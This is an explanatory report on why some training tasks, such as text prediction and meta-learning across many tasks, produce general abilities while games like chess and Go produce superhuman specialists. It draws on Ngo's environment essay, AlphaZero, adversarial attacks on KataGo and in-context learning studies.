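# Which tasks select for general intelligence, and whether any select for superintelligence

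## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Developers make most modern AI systems by optimisation. They fix a task, measure how well a program does it, and let a computer adjust the program for as long as the measurement keeps improving. The program's abilities depend heavily on the task. Programs optimised for chess or Go beat every human at those games and can do nothing else. Programs optimised to predict the next word of human writing turned out to translate, summarise, write software and answer exam questions, although nobody had trained them for each of those jobs. What makes some tasks produce general abilities and others only narrow ones? Would any task keep producing more capable systems, past human ability, if the optimisation never stopped?

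*The limit of language models*, a LessWrong post, argues that hard optimisation for most cognitive tasks, such as Go, does not converge on general intelligence, but that optimisation for text prediction does and can scale to superintelligence. The argument is that human writing records so much of the world that predicting it arbitrarily well would require understanding far beyond a human's. The post acknowledges that this is a very nontrivial claim, and *The Limit of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) disputes it. Judging between them requires terms that apply to Go, text and anything else a developer might train on.

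### Tasks, scores and optimisers

A task is what a system must do and the situations in which it must do it. The score is the number that the optimisation raises, such as a win rate, a reward or the accuracy of a prediction. For text, the usual measure is predictive loss, which is the average surprise of the next item, measured in bits. If the predictor gave the word that came next a probability of one half, the surprise is one bit; if it gave a probability of one eighth, the surprise is three bits. Better predictions have a lower loss, so raising the score means lowering the loss.

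The optimiser is the procedure that changes the system. For neural networks it is usually some form of gradient descent, which calculates what small change to each of the network's adjustable numbers would improve the score on a batch of examples, makes those changes, and repeats. The trained system is the system that results when the optimiser stops. Optimisation pressure is the amount of search, training or selection used to improve the score.

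The optimiser is distinct from the system it trains, though the two are easily confused. A task can produce an ability without producing a system that pursues a high score on the task. In the discussion under *The limit of language models*, one participant insists on this distinction, arguing that training optimised language models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), but it does not follow that the models themselves optimise for prediction.

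The definition of a task includes the situations a system faces because they can change which systems score well, even when the skill has the same name. Suppose the task is to add two two-digit numbers, and the score is the share of correct answers. There are 90 two-digit numbers and so 8,100 possible questions. A system can get full marks either by storing all the answers or by learning how to add. If the numbers are twenty digits long, there are about 8 × 10³⁹ possible questions. No machine could store that many answers, so only a system with a procedure for adding can score well.

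A task selects for a property if raising the score, within given resources, tends to produce systems that have the property. Twenty-digit addition selects for a procedure for adding, because there are too many answers to store. Two-digit addition may do so too if the system has room for only a few hundred answers. We can also ask whether a task selects for properties other than general intelligence, such as a world model, meaning information inside a system that predicts how its environment will respond to actions.

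### What counts as general

A narrow system does well only on the task its training targeted, so even a perfect adding machine is narrow. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve a wide range of tasks, including ones not met in training. A sign of it is transfer, which is improvement on tasks outside the training. Superintelligence is general intelligence far above the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

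*General intelligence*, an explanatory article, illustrates the idea by comparing humans with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human who has seen both can imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Humans learn an enormous variety of domains for which evolution gave them no instincts. Chimpanzees, whose brains are a third the size of ours, learn far fewer.

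That identifies the phenomenon without defining it exactly, and the field has no agreed definition that does. Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, said in the podcast episode *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* that the term refers to something whose mechanism people do not yet understand. He said generality can mean coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a few demonstrations, or acting coherently over weeks and months. He thinks these are connected, because a system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, while varied environments, scarce data and long stretches of time all force it to do more with less.

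Some people dispute whether humans themselves are generally intelligent. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest chess player ever, loses to good chess programs. On this view, human adaptability looks general only because people judge it by the tasks that evolution made them good at. *General intelligence* concedes that humans are not perfectly general. But the definition above is about how much humans can learn rather than how well they perform, and Carlsen, unlike the chess programs, also speaks languages and reads maps.

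People also disagree about whether generality comes in degrees. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a forum essay, treats it as binary and says a system's capabilities jump once it has it. *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* adds that nearly all humans have it and fall short of superintelligence only because the brain has limited computing power and the general part of the mind cannot rewrite the rest. A commenter on the same essay doubts that any such threshold remains to be crossed, comparing cognition to computation, where the last threshold is low because very simple machines can run any program given enough memory. Ngo told Filan that he does not think of general intelligence as binary.

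The choice of task depends on whether general intelligence has a threshold or comes in degrees. If there is a threshold, a task only has to push a system past it, and more computing power might then be enough for further gains. If it comes in degrees, the pressure has to continue at every level, and a task that stops rewarding improvement at human level will tend to leave systems there. Present systems seem more like the second case, since they are broad in some ways and oddly weak in others.

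A related dispute is over what counts as evidence of superhuman ability. In late October 2026, DragonGod wrote in the forum thread *DragonGod's Shortform* that AI systems already looked like superhuman programmers and mathematicians to a layperson. One commenter replied that neither "mathematics" nor "programming" names a single ability that a system could master. The commenter used search as an example. Libraries, indexes, web search and language models have each taken over part of what people once called searching, but the rest still depends on somebody thinking about what to look for. If the commenter is right, a superhuman score in a domain shows mastery of the kinds of thinking that the score measured, but perhaps not of the others in that domain.

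### Three questions to put to a task

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (July 2020), Ngo asked how much generally intelligent systems outperform other systems in a given training environment, and how straightforward the path to a generally intelligent system is there. By "training environment" he meant the simulated world or body of data on which a system trains.

Ngo pictured both questions in terms of a loss landscape, a map on which every point is one possible setting of a network's numbers and the height of the ground is the loss. Training moves downhill in small steps. The first question is how low the general systems lie compared with everything else on the map. The second is whether the slopes usually lead towards them or into a local minimum, a hollow from which every small step goes up even though much lower ground lies elsewhere.

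In this report, incentive means how much better general systems score on a task than narrow systems of the same size. Size must be fixed because a large enough table of stored answers can match any system on any finite set of questions. Reachability means whether training can produce a general system through steps that each raise the score.

A task can strongly favour an ability without giving training a way to find it. Twenty-digit addition can be scored by marking each answer wholly right or wholly wrong, or by giving credit for each correct digit. A system that can add has an overwhelming advantage under both rules, but only the second lets training find such a system. Under the first rule, a blind guesser succeeds about once in 10²⁰ tries, and a system that has learned to get the last digit right and guesses the others succeeds about once in 10¹⁹. Both successes are too rare to occur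 in practice, so the optimiser gets no signal that the second system is better. Under the second rule, learning to get the last digit right raises the score from about 10% to about 14.5%, and learning to carry raises it again.

Animals face the same difficulty. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* points out that a reward for survival alone would come too late to teach an animal anything, because the animal would already be dead. Evolution instead gave animals intermediate rewards for food, warmth, play and exploration.

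Go fails for the opposite reason. Training steadily improves play to a superhuman level, but a general mind has little advantage over a specialised Go program of the same size.

Neither of Ngo's questions covers what happens after a general system appears, so asking about superintelligence requires a third question, about the task's ceiling. The ceiling is the level of ability beyond which greater ability earns no further score. An examination in twenty school subjects, with marks for partial answers, might favour broad ability and let training approach it by small steps, but a system that already had full marks would gain nothing by becoming cleverer.

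All of this assumes that the network could implement a general system, as Ngo says when he sets up his questions. A commenter under *The limit of language models* makes the same point about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It does a limited amount of computation for each token, so there may be abilities that no training could have given it.

### Selecting for intelligence and requiring it

Computer scientists sometimes call a problem AI-complete, meaning that solving it would require general intelligence. The term is modeled on "NP-complete" from complexity theory, but it lacks that term's strict mathematical definition. People have often been wrong about which problems qualify. Many once expected, for example, that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the best humans at chess.

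Even a correct label for a problem describes only the solution, not whether training will reach it. Running a profitable company for ten years may well require general intelligence, but a newly initialised network that receives a single score at the end of the decade will never learn to do it.

The label "AI-complete" also describes only what a top score requires. If narrow tricks can earn 95% of the available score on a task and only the last 5% requires real breadth, a training run could stall permanently at 95%. A task can select for general intelligence without being AI-complete if narrow solutions exist but take more room, or are harder to find, than a general one. Two-digit addition with little memory is a small example, because a general method for adding can take less room than a table of every sum.

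### Easy paths and hard paths

Ngo set out two hypotheses about how often tasks have both a strong incentive for generality and a general system that training can reach. The easy paths hypothesis is that in many environments, general systems far outscore the rest and training can reach them by following favourable gradients. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among complex collections of many tasks, and that most training gets stuck at a local optimum with a set of specialised skills. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, observed that the hard paths hypothesis can be true even if a general system would be the best possible one in most environments, because training may not find it.

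Ngo thought the hard version plausible, mainly because of what had happened with earlier tasks. Chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft had each seemed to need general intelligence, but narrow systems mastered all three. He attributed this to the fact that a score measures performance on a specific task, so developers have no principled way to reward a system for doing the task in a way that transfers to others. Large networks can even memorise random feedback. Training on many tasks helps, but no collection comes close to the full variety that a general system should handle. Regularisation techniques, which discourage a network from fitting its examples too closely, might also help. But Ngo thought it was poorly understood whether they could produce transfer as broad as that of humans, who do mathematics without having evolved for it. He gave little weight to human evolution, the one known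 success, because nobody would be here to ask the question if it had failed.

Developers can design environments on purpose, which evolution could not. Ngo allowed for this, noting that an AI system can learn from existing text and need not invent language. Other ingredients seemed harder to supply. Flexible tool use is difficult to simulate, and a system meant to produce new scientific theories might need thousands or millions of example theories before it learned to reason instead of repeating what it had seen. He also warned anyone confident of having found the right task that earlier researchers had been confident too.

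DeepMind, Ngo's former employer, may be an example. Ngo later told the physicist Steve Hsu that when he worked there, its leaders believed that intelligence needed data from a body acting in a world. Some of its researchers wanted to extend self-play, in which a system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, to ever richer environments. Very little of the work was on language.

In a comment on Ngo's post, the writer Gwern objected that a lack of environments was not holding the field back. Nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a good simulator, researchers had not run out of Atari games, and GPT-3 had not completed even one pass through its training text. Gwern thought few people who train game-playing agents would say their biggest bottleneck was having solved every available environment.

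Ngo granted that the claim was much weaker for 2020 than for the decades ahead, but he thought the objection missed the point. In his view, slow progress on Go or Atari is little evidence about whether a different environment would bring general intelligence closer. As a test, he asked whether anyone in the field would know what to train on if they had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power.

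Later practice gives some support to both views. Developers now put a great deal of work into building training environments. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3, Runway's Interactive Worlds, Disney's Alliance With OpenAI*, a newsletter issue from deeplearning.ai, describes them building many simulated settings in which a model practises a narrow set of tasks, such as using a web browser. DragonGod reports the same for engineering and office work. Developers would probably not do this if the choice of task made no difference. But the newsletter adds that a typical human generalises to a far wider range of tasks with vastly less text and practice. Adding environments one job at a time is what we would expect if developers had no single environment that was enough by itself.

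GPT-3 had already changed both Ngo's and Shah's views by the time of the exchange. Shah wrote that hard paths had been one of the central reasons he expected general AI later than many colleagues did. GPT-3 showed quite a lot of generality after training only on text prediction, so he now thought it more likely that the environment would be easy to design, and he expected general AI sooner. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

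Ngo still did not accept the easy paths view, however. He considered GPT-3, which handled language well but arguably could not reason, to be the same kind of evidence as a chess program's narrowness, though significantly weaker. Another commenter attributed the failure to the architecture and suggested that a better learning algorithm might learn to reason from the same text. Ngo and Shah replied that reasoning is something a network learns, so if text prediction failed to produce it, the task probably did not require it.

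The premise of that argument now looks wrong, if DragonGod's description of today's programmers and mathematicians is even roughly right. But text prediction alone may not have been enough. Developers now add long training on problems whose answers a program can check, and both kinds of training contribute to the reasoning of current systems.

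## Why chess, Go and similar games produced specialists

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that programs able to beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence". They would be as temperamental as people and might turn down a game because they would rather discuss poetry.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis returned to this passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, won a 1996 match against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Davis thought events had already disproved the forecast. Deep Blue could beat almost anyone at chess, but all it could do was produce the next move. It could not answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or what checkmate is. Davis credited Kasparov's win to a power of abstraction that Deep Blue lacked. Kasparov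 could step outside the game, find the program's weaknesses and play to exploit them.

That advantage did not last long in chess. In 1996, Drew McDermott told students in his introductory artificial intelligence course that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. Deep Blue beat Kasparov the following May, and McDermott (1997) admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that he and many others had been wrong.

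### From handwritten chess knowledge to self-play

Deep Blue was narrow because its engineers built knowledge of chess into it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how such programs work, using the engine Stockfish as an example. Experts list features of a position, such as the pieces each side has left, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Each feature gets a weight, and the weighted sum is the program's estimate of who is winning. The program then searches through millions of sequences of moves and replies, skipping those it can prove irrelevant, and picks the move with the best outcome against the strongest defence. Adapting such a program to another problem takes a great deal of human work.

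AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, is a better test of what the task itself selects for because nobody gave it advice about good play. Silver and colleagues supplied the rules of a game and a neural network with random settings, then trained the network by repeating one cycle.

The network takes a board position and outputs a list of probabilities, p, for the possible moves. It also outputs a forecast of the result, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

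Before each move, the program runs a tree search. It plays out many continuations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions, and that the search has not tried often. The more often the search tried a move, the higher that move's probability in a second list, π. This list is usually better than p because it includes what the program found by looking ahead.

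The program chooses moves for both sides from π until the game ends with a result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in forecasting the result. If the network put v at 0.6 and the player then lost, the error is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56; after a draw it would have been 0.36. The second term is lowest when p matches π, so the network learns to guess immediately what the search took many steps to find. The third term is regularisation, which penalises large weights in the network. The improved network plays the next games, its searches start from better guesses, and the cycle repeats.

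AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, and Elmo, the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), in less than two. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

But the cycle rewards only knowledge of the game. The network's only input is the position, z records who won, and π covers only moves in that game, so knowing French or physics could not reduce either of the first two terms. The third term penalizes such knowledge, since it pushes towards zero any number in the network that helps with neither forecast. A general mind of the same size would have to use some of its capacity for things that don't help it win, so it should play worse, which makes the incentive for generality negative in this report's terms.

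General ability might still help if practice were scarce. A person who has played only fifty games of chess benefits a lot from analogies, advice and reasoning from principles. AlphaZero did not need these because it trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, nearly 2.9 billion in all, from games produced by 5,000 specialised processors. When a computer can simulate a game's exact rules with little computation, practice is almost unlimited, which removes much of the advantage of learning quickly.

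The word "general" in the title of the AlphaZero paper refers to the learning algorithm, which DeepMind's researchers wrote before training began. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program could be both general and strong, because one architecture mastered three games. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the training produced three specialists.

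Making the game bigger does not change this. *Learning to Play* puts the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi, so a network has to generalise, as it does for twenty-digit addition. But every position in a given game has the same pieces, rules and goal, so the network needs only a procedure for that game. StarCraft II added hidden information and real-time play, and DeepMind's AlphaStar still reached Grandmaster level in 2019 as a specialist.

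### Superhuman Go programs with gaps in their Go

A program that beats every human at Go may still not understand the game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, when they attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by much the same cycle as AlphaZero.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

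The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo running without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and this adversary lost its next 1,000 games. When they repeated the attack against the protected version, the new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

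More search made KataGo less vulnerable to the adversary but did not solve the problem. Go researchers measure search in visits, the number of steps the tree search takes before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, but the adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

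The adversary beats KataGo, but it is not a better Go player, since it loses to human amateurs and KataGo beats them. These results form a circle, which would be impossible if win rate measured a single underlying quantity such as understanding of Go.

People could use the attack too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would practically never lose. This is close to what Davis thought Kasparov had done in 1996.

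Although idealised forms of self-play provably end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, actual training can leave a weakness like this after millions of games because the program plays only opponents that share its misjudgements. If neither copy can attack a ring, misjudging rings loses neither of them a game, so the results don't distinguish a network that has learned a sound rule from one that uses a shortcut. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method of judging whether a group of stones is safe, which breaks down on large groups.

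The developer thought the type of network might be responsible. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training a strong Go program that used a transformer, an architecture that can relate distant points directly. The program had the same weakness. The researchers consider self-play a likely remaining cause, though their experiments do not rule out a problem with deep learning more generally.

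Tseng and colleagues also tested two ways of training the weakness out. KataGo's developer had begun starting a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings on the board. The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a winning strategy and KataGo then trained against it. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against the defended programs. The figure for KataGo with 65,536 visits in December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by the institute FAR.AI.

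| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| KataGo, May 2024, with newer attacks added to its training | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
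| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer in place of the convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

Training on an attack protected KataGo from that attack, and the nine-round version also beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But attackers could often beat it again by using a ring with a slightly different shape or different stones inside it. A human novice can defend against all these variants after hearing once how the trick works. KataGo needed new examples for each, which suggests that it had learned responses to particular rings rather than the general idea.

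The defences gave some protection. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program when the program used 512 visits won only 4% when the program used 4,096. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. They also acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. The comparison with humans is a little unfair, because nobody has trained an attacker on huge numbers of games against a frozen copy of a human professional. Such training might well find blind spots in people too.

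Even so, the result matters for any task that a developer hopes will produce general intelligence. Optimisation fixes the errors that lower the score in situations that come up in training. If training on a game with complete rules, perfect feedback and unlimited practice can leave a flaw that an amateur would notice, a high score on a broader task is weak evidence of sound understanding in situations that were rare in training.

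### Does hard optimisation always favour specialists?

Games might be a special case, or they might be examples of a general rule. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that the AI researcher Yann LeCun co-wrote, argues for the general rule. It holds that, with limited resources, a system that concentrates on one task should beat one that spends part of its capacity on others. Its examples are species that outcompete generalists in their own niche, and AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that reached record accuracy by working only on the shapes of proteins. The paper predicts that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins less well than a specialist, unless it contained separate specialists of its own.

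They also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, no single method of learning or optimisation works best on every problem. Suppose, for example, that the task is to predict the tenth digit of a string of zeros and ones from the first nine. There are 1,024 such strings. Every nine-digit beginning continues with a zero in one string and a one in another, so any prediction rule is right on exactly 512 of them. A rule can do better than chance only if some strings come up more often than others and the rule suits the more common ones.

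Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that performance requires assumptions about the problem, and that a truly general method is therefore impossible. They are right about the assumptions, but the theorem gives specialists no advantage either, since a specialised rule also gets 512 out of 1,024. It shows only that a learner must suit some class of problems, and leaves open how wide that class can be. The class could be chess positions, or it could be problems that arise in a world with stable physical laws, lasting objects and people who want things. The second class may include nearly everything people care about.

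Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had a similar disagreement with LeCun's side. He said they were confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that human brains are extremely general because they can in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with finite time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but almost all of the other problems are noise. Fewer than one in 500 long strings of zeros and ones have a description at least ten digits shorter than the string itself, because there are not enough short descriptions. The rest contain almost no pattern for any learner to find, so failing to predict them hardly matters.

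The argument from limited capacity is stronger, but its force depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose each of ten tasks needs one unit of capacity, and nine tenths of that unit is the same for all ten. Ten specialists need ten units in total. A single system that stores the common part once needs 0.9 + 10 × 0.1, or 1.9 units. If the score covers all ten tasks, the single system uses capacity much more efficiently. If the score covers only one, a specialist still has the advantage, because it can do that task equally well with one unit and use the other 0.9 to do it better. This was the case for AlphaZero's chess network, which was scored only on chess.

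The benefit of sharing has some theoretical support. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, extend a standard guaranteed limit on how far a system's errors on new examples can exceed its errors in training. Learning from n related tasks instead of one tightens this limit by a factor of about √n, so a hundred tasks would tighten it about tenfold. The intuition is that examples from each task also teach what the tasks have in common. However, a tighter limit gives little indication of how much a real network gains. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, but point out that training on several tasks can also lower performance when the tasks compete for capacity or require conflicting changes to the network's numbers.

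Their proposal may also not be for narrow systems. The "superhuman adaptable intelligence" of their title is a system that can learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it picks up new skills. This report counts learning as part of general intelligence, so such a system would be general even if each skill it acquired were highly specialised. Their evidence about AlphaFold and similar programs concerns finished specialists, and does not show that a narrow learner is the best way to produce them. So far people, who are general learners, have designed specialists such as AlphaFold, Deep Blue and AlphaZero.

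### Scoring how fast a system learns

A fixed game rewards skill regardless of how a system acquired it. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns instead. Goldfeder and colleagues quote his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what was built into the system, how much experience it received and how different the new problems were from the old. With enough practice or built-in knowledge, a system can reach almost any level of skill on a fixed task, so skill alone is little evidence of its ability to learn. AlphaZero, for example, gained its skill through extensive practice. Under Chollet's definition, a player who became strong after fifty games would score far above one who needed billions of positions.

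Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks try to do this with abstract pattern puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. Memorizing many answers to earlier puzzles should help little if the new ones really are different.

Dhar and colleagues doubt that such tests measure general competence. In 2025 they compared language models' results on the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks with their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that the orderings differed considerably. This is evidence against treating an ARC score as a measure of overall ability, but it is not decisive. Voters may prefer answers that are pleasant or well formatted, and a system could learn new rules quickly without being good at writing such answers.

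They instead measure breadth directly. They take a system's average success over a wide distribution of tasks and examine how that success varies with difficulty. If ψ(h) is the system's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, they define generality as Γ = 1/S, where S is the spread of ψ along the difficulty scale. A system that solves everything up to some level and then fails should score higher than one whose successes are scattered.

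Training on Γ alone would select for weak systems. If a system solves every task up to difficulty H and none beyond, their formula gives S² = H³/12. Doubling H makes S² eight times as large and reduces Γ to about 35% of its former value, so a system that could solve only the very easiest tasks would score highest. Γ can still be useful for comparing systems of similar ability.

ARC-style puzzles test learning only while their rules are new to the system. Once developers train a system on many similar puzzles, it can score well through practice, as AlphaZero did. Dhar and colleagues warn that models learn tricks specific to any fixed benchmark. To keep rewarding the ability to learn, a developer would have to keep supplying new tasks that the system's existing tricks don't solve.

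## When many different tasks force one general solution

When a system with limited capacity is scored on thousands of different tasks, it may not have room for a separate trick for each. A single method that handles all of them can then be the most compact way to score well. This capacity argument is the main reason to expect varied training to produce general systems. If the score covers only chess, limited capacity favours a specialist instead.

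Suppose a network needs 1 million bits to store a separate trick for each task, while a general method needs 1 billion bits plus 1,000 bits per task to describe the task. For n tasks, the tricks need 1,000,000 × n bits and the general method needs 1,000,000,000 + 1,000 × n, so the general method is smaller once there are more than about 1,001 tasks. The tricks need about a tenth as many bits as the general method for 100 tasks, and about ten times as many for 10,000.

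This works only if storage is scarce, or if training favours solutions that use less of it. A network with room for ten billion bits could store all 10,000 tricks instead. The example also leaves out methods that each cover some of the tasks. Suppose the 10,000 tasks fall into ten families, and a method that covers one family takes 50 million bits. Ten such methods, with the task descriptions, need 510 million bits, about half of what the fully general method needs. The general method becomes the smallest option only when the tasks come from more than twenty such families. So the number of tasks matters less than the number of different kinds of task, and training doesn't select for more breadth than those kinds require.

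Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, tested how much storage a network needs to learn a separate trick for each task. They made many tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels and shuffling which label went with each digit, differently for each task. A simple network saw one scrambled image at a time and had to give the right label. The number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size, as we would expect if each task takes up a fixed amount of storage.

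The researchers then switched to a transformer that was given a series of labelled images from one task before labelling a new one. Once this network was large enough and had trained on enough tasks, the limit on the number of tasks seemed to disappear. It could also do tasks it had not been trained on.

### Learning to learn

The transformer did not need to store a description of each task, because the labelled examples in its input showed how the current task worked. Researchers call this learning to learn, or meta-learning. Training is slow and takes a huge number of examples from many tasks, but the trained network can learn a new task from a handful of examples without changing its weights. When a transformer does this from examples in its input, it is usually called in-context learning.

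*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a maze. An agent that trains in one maze learns the way through that maze, while one that trains in many different mazes learns how to explore a new one.

They also work out what the best possible learner would do. Suppose training picks a task θ with probability P(θ) and produces a series of observations from it, without revealing which task it is. If the score is predictive loss, the predictor with the lowest average loss is

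π(next | past) = Σ P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past)

where the sum runs over all the training tasks. The ideal system considers every task it might be facing. It weighs each one by how common it was in training and how well it explains the observations so far, and then averages their predictions. This is Bayesian inference, with the mix of training tasks as the prior, meaning the probabilities it starts from.

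Suppose each task is to predict the tosses of one coin, and that in training half the coins are fair and half land heads 90% of the time. After three heads in a row, the ideal predictor puts the probability that the coin is biased at about 85%, and the probability of another head at about 84%.

Suppose the predictor is then given a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. The tosses fit the fair coin far better than the coin biased towards heads, so the predictor's probability for heads settles at one half and stays there, however many tosses follow. More tosses can't correct this because its prior gave zero probability to a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. If the training coins had included every possible bias equally often, the ideal probability for heads would be (heads + 1) ÷ (tosses + 2). After 100 tosses with ten heads, that gives about 11%.

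The theory therefore limits how general such a system will be. A system that optimises the score perfectly learns well across the training distribution, but the score doesn't reward it for learning anything else. Rare tasks are much less of a problem than absent ones. The ideal learner's total surprise is at most log₂(1/P(θ)) bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the task from the start, where P(θ) is the task's probability in training. A task that made up one in 1,024 of those in training therefore adds at most ten bits, even over a very long sequence. There is no such guarantee for a task with a probability of zero.

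The limit can be very wide if the training distribution is very wide. Ortega and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which every computer program that prints a sequence counts as a task and shorter programs are more likely. The ideal learner for that distribution could learn any pattern that a program can produce. But its predictions require a sum over infinitely many programs, which no computer can calculate exactly, so any real system would have to approximate it.

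*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents on prediction problems and on bandit problems, in which an agent has to find out which of several options gives the most reward. The trained agents behaved like the optimal ones, and the internal workings of the two were similar enough that one could approximately simulate the other.

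For harder problems, the theory's assumptions may fail. Ortega and colleagues describe it as a very strong assumption that training finds the best solution. The network must be able to represent that solution, with enough memory to track what it has seen, and gradient descent must find it. The theory also does not predict what the network will do with kinds of input absent from training, such as much longer sequences. Ortega and colleagues knew of no rigorous way to determine which property a set of tasks must have to produce a given ability.

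### How many tasks it takes

Kirsch and colleagues saw three stages as they increased the number of scrambled-digit tasks. With few tasks, the transformer memorised all of them and did not improve as it saw more examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given, so it improved only on the training tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it learned from the examples even when the task was new.

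A transformer trained only on scrambled digits could also learn to sort other kinds of image, and it did as well on pictures of clothing as one trained on clothing. The table shows how often it labelled the hundredth image correctly after seeing 99 labelled ones, compared with a network that learned from the same examples by ordinary gradient descent. Each set of images has ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

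| Images | Transformer trained on scrambled digits | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| Small colour photographs | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The transformer learned better than gradient descent on every dataset, but it did poorly on photographs. Its accuracy on the colour photographs rose to about 45% when the researchers passed the images through a network already trained on photographs before giving them to the transformer. The general learning method worked much better when the system also had knowledge of the subject.

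*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem for which the researchers could calculate both the ideal memorising answer and the ideal general one. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each example consists of another list of eight numbers, x, and an output, y. To get y, the researchers multiply each number in w by its partner in x, add up the results and add random noise. The transformer sees up to 16 examples and predicts y at each step. In training, w always comes from a fixed set of lists.

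The ideal memoriser uses Bayesian inference to average the stored lists, weighting each by how well it fits the examples so far. The ideal general method is ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates w from the examples and works for lists that never appeared in training. The memoriser has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so in theory a fully optimised network should end up like it.

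With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the memoriser. With more tasks it became less like the memoriser, and it crossed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more examples per task made the network more like the memoriser below this threshold but more like ridge regression above it, even though ridge regression scores slightly worse on the training tasks.

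The network was therefore more general than the theory of the ideal learner predicts, because it did not fully optimise its score. The score slightly favoured memorising, so something else about the network or its training must have led the network to the general method.

Limited capacity seems to be part of the explanation. A smaller network had a much lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that network deeper or wider raised it. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights like the one in AlphaZero's training, lowered the threshold but also made the network's predictions worse. However, widening the larger network did not change its threshold, so limited capacity is probably not the full explanation.

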